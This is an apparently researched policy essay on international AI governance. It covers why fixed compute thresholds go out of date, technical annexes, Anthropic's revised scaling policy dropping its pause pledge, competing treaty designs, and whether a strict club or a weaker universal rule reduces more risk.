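*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, if a trigger were set at the computing power used to train today's largest model, in about 20 months it would be a tenth of what the largest model then required, and in a little over three years a hundredth. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described 10²⁵ FLOP as "at the frontier" and 10²⁶ as above it. By the count made the following month, two models had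 passed 10²⁶.

A fixed trigger can also become too lenient. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects any fixed threshold to become outdated soon. Suppose a rule requires tests for models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount a model needs today to give dangerous help with a biological weapon. If that amount halves each year, then three years from now a developer could train an equally dangerous model with an eighth of the computing power, and the rule would not require a test.

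Some models perform better when they use more computing power to answer, so a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that they all count the computing power used in training, and that none attaches a duty to computing power used after training.

The same fixed threshold could require developers to test many ordinary models while exempting some dangerous small ones. Governments worried about costs would want to raise it, and those worried about risk would want to lower it. Under a consensus rule, each side could block the other, as African and Western governments did over conflict diamonds.

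AI tests also go out of date. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions of the company's safety rules between September 2023 and February 2026, and another took effect on 2 April. A company can revise its rules without asking any government. The Kimberley Process's participants have not changed their main definition since 2002, and a treaty that named particular AI tests would need revision far more often than that definition.

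### A treaty or a technical annex?

Negotiators could put the rule in a treaty and the numbers in an annex that a smaller body can update. Parties to CITES do something similar when they decide by a two-thirds vote which species to protect. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's AI threshold without taking a new law through the full legislative process.

The EU's experience also shows the limits of this method, because an annex stays current only if someone updates it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the law allows updates but includes no formula for making them, and cites a recommendation to raise the compute threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still listed the threshold as 10²⁵. The delay may have been deliberate, since a lower threshold covers more models.

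A fixed number lets governments know what they are accepting. With an annex, a small group of experts could later require tests of models that a government had expected to be exempt. India objected to outside lawmaking of this kind during the debate on Resolution 1540, and the United States would probably object to it now. The treaty could limit the experts' power by letting them move the trigger only within a set range, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

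The annex should also specify what happens if its members cannot agree on a new trigger. If the old one stays in force, whoever benefits from it can stall. The trigger could instead fall by half each year unless a two-thirds majority sets another figure. Governments with large developers would then have a reason to negotiate, because delay would bring more of their models under the rule. They would also resist this default while the treaty was being written, so some of the bargaining would happen earlier.

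A formula might be easier to accept. The treaty could require tests of any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest known training run. This threshold would rise with the frontier without a vote, but it would miss small models that had become dangerous. The technical body would still need the power to add those models to the testing requirement, and developers would have to report their largest training runs honestly.

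### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A safety standard can weaken without any new members or vetoes. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains that general commitment.

Anthropic explains the revision as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose influence. The company now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

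The policy keeps narrower commitments to delay that apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

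According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, emphasises in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. The new policy also added regular public risk reports, some with outside reviewers. But it dropped the promise to pause regardless of competitors, so the overall change is mixed.

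Anthropic did not need another party's consent to weaken its promise, so this was not dilution in the sense used for the other cases. Competition is a plausible cause, but the main evidence for it is Anthropic's own explanation, and the company has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, has not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise in anticipation of that situation.

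The revision nevertheless weakens the case for keeping a strict rule within a small group. Members that face serious competition from outsiders may lower their own standard even if nobody uses a veto. One of Anthropic's remaining commitments applies only when its competitors are careful too, which suggests that a broader rule could raise members' standards instead.

### Designs for an international standard

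Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an organisation that would certify countries for their oversight of AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed an international agency alongside an agreement on advanced chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how a treaty capping training compute might relax its limits.

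| | Certification of countries, 2023 | AI agency and chips agreement, 2025 | Cap on training compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Open: weighted votes, reserved seats or consensus | Majority findings, if the agency copied the IAEA | A new body sets conditions for relaxing the cap |
| Different duties | Common minimum standards; states choose how to apply them and can get help with monitoring | Perhaps different duties for leading and other states, as in the NPT | Same cap for all members |
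| Pressure | Import bans and export controls | Access to advanced chips | Mainly damage to a violator's reputation |
| Main objection | Powerful states disagree and fear losing secrets | Countries with less access may see a second-class status | Governments may reject the body's judgment of what is safe |

Trager and colleagues borrowed much of their plan from the FATF and from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. Their proposed organisation would check whether each country's regulators enforced common standards, and members could refuse products that depended on AI from uncertified countries. A stronger version would make these trade restrictions a condition of a country's own certification. A government that wanted to spare an ally would then have to get the rules changed or risk losing its own certification. Restrictions would therefore apply by default instead of needing members'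 agreement each time, much as WTO trade rulings take effect unless members reject them by consensus.

The plan depends on large markets staying in it. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might follow or abandon the automatic penalties. The United States and China would be the most important countries to certify and the hardest to punish. Reserved seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, like those on the IAEA's Board, might persuade the two countries to join, but would give them more influence over decisions about themselves.

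Their example of a trigger was a licence requirement for models above 10²⁴ FLOP, with the threshold to be adjusted over time. By March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* already described that level as "below the frontier".

The 2025 design divides the work between several institutions. The agency would begin by evaluating frontier models, then build on the network of national AI safety institutes and the AI summits. The chips agreement would later reinforce the agency's safeguards, giving it more leverage over an outvoted country than the IAEA has. But the design also includes an American-led partnership to develop frontier AI, and China might see the agency as a way to protect that partnership's lead.

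Finke deals most directly with what happens after a rule is in force. His example treaty covers NATO's members and China and leaves out some less capable countries. He recommends a fixed period under the cap, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty ends as its own terms provide or when all its parties consent. Without a clause for relaxing the cap, one member could therefore keep it in force after the others had concluded it was no longer needed.

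Finke would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He chose that period because developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. A short notice period might make governments more willing to join. But it would also make threats to leave more credible, and a leading state could use such a threat to demand a weaker rule.

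These designs need ways to check compliance. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), governments may refuse to limit their own development if they cannot trust others to do the same. But researchers have given less attention to who would decide how to respond after an inspector found a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, explicitly leaves out enforcement and collective decision-making. A camera in a data centre could provide evidence against an American or Chinese developer, but a government with a veto could stop the others from acting on it.

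### A strict club or a weaker rule for everyone?

A strict club can reduce less risk than a weaker universal rule if it leaves out a pivotal state. Suppose developers in the club's countries create 60 per cent of the risk and developers elsewhere create the other 40 per cent. The club's rule removes 80 per cent of the risk from its own developers, or 48 per cent of the total. A universal rule that removes only half of the risk everywhere does slightly better. In general, the universal rule is better if

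*w* > *s* × *c*,

where *w* is the share of risk it removes, *s* is the share that the club removes among its own developers, and *c* is the club's share of the total risk.

If the club drives developers responsible for 10 of its 60 points to countries outside, it will remove only 40 per cent of the total. The universal rule will also remove only 40 per cent if new members apply it so badly that it is half as effective outside the club as inside. A government choosing between the two would therefore need to know how likely developers are to move and how well reluctant states would enforce a rule they had accepted under pressure.

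The calculation adds risks together, which does not suit open-weight models because one dangerous release can undo the benefit of strict rules elsewhere. For these models, a moderate limit that covers every capable developer would be more valuable than a very strict one that leaves a developer out.

A club may also lose support because it excludes people who bear the risks. Trager and colleagues note that less advanced states are wary of being excluded from decisions about technologies with global effects. Without these states' cooperation, the club would have more difficulty monitoring data centres abroad and learning about incidents. The club could partly address the objection by giving outsiders a formal hearing and help with testing, without giving each one a veto.

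A strict club is the better choice if it includes the United States, China and the main chip suppliers, and if its members can update the technical rules by majority vote. Other countries would then have little ability to build a competing frontier model, and could join once they met the standard. An American-led club without China would be much weaker, even if all its members agreed on a demanding rule.

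This advantage could shrink over time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and find that enforcement gets harder as dangerous capabilities require less computing power. More countries and companies can then break the rules, and hidden computing facilities become harder to detect. States that are not pivotal today could become so, and a club that waits too long to widen its membership may then have to negotiate with many more governments that can do serious harm.

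A weaker universal rule makes more sense if a pivotal state rejects the strict version but would apply the weaker one in practice. The weaker rule needs at least one duty that reduces risk, such as running a test whose results another party can check. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects with China could be a step toward such a duty, but it would not by itself stop either country from releasing a dangerous model.

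Governments may be able to adopt universal rules without diluting the club's standards if the universal text sets a minimum and expressly lets the club demand more. The club's stricter release limit would then remain in force even if the least willing state accepted only a weaker one. The club's developers would still compete with foreign companies held to the weaker limit, so the club would probably have to apply its own limit to every model sold in its members' markets.
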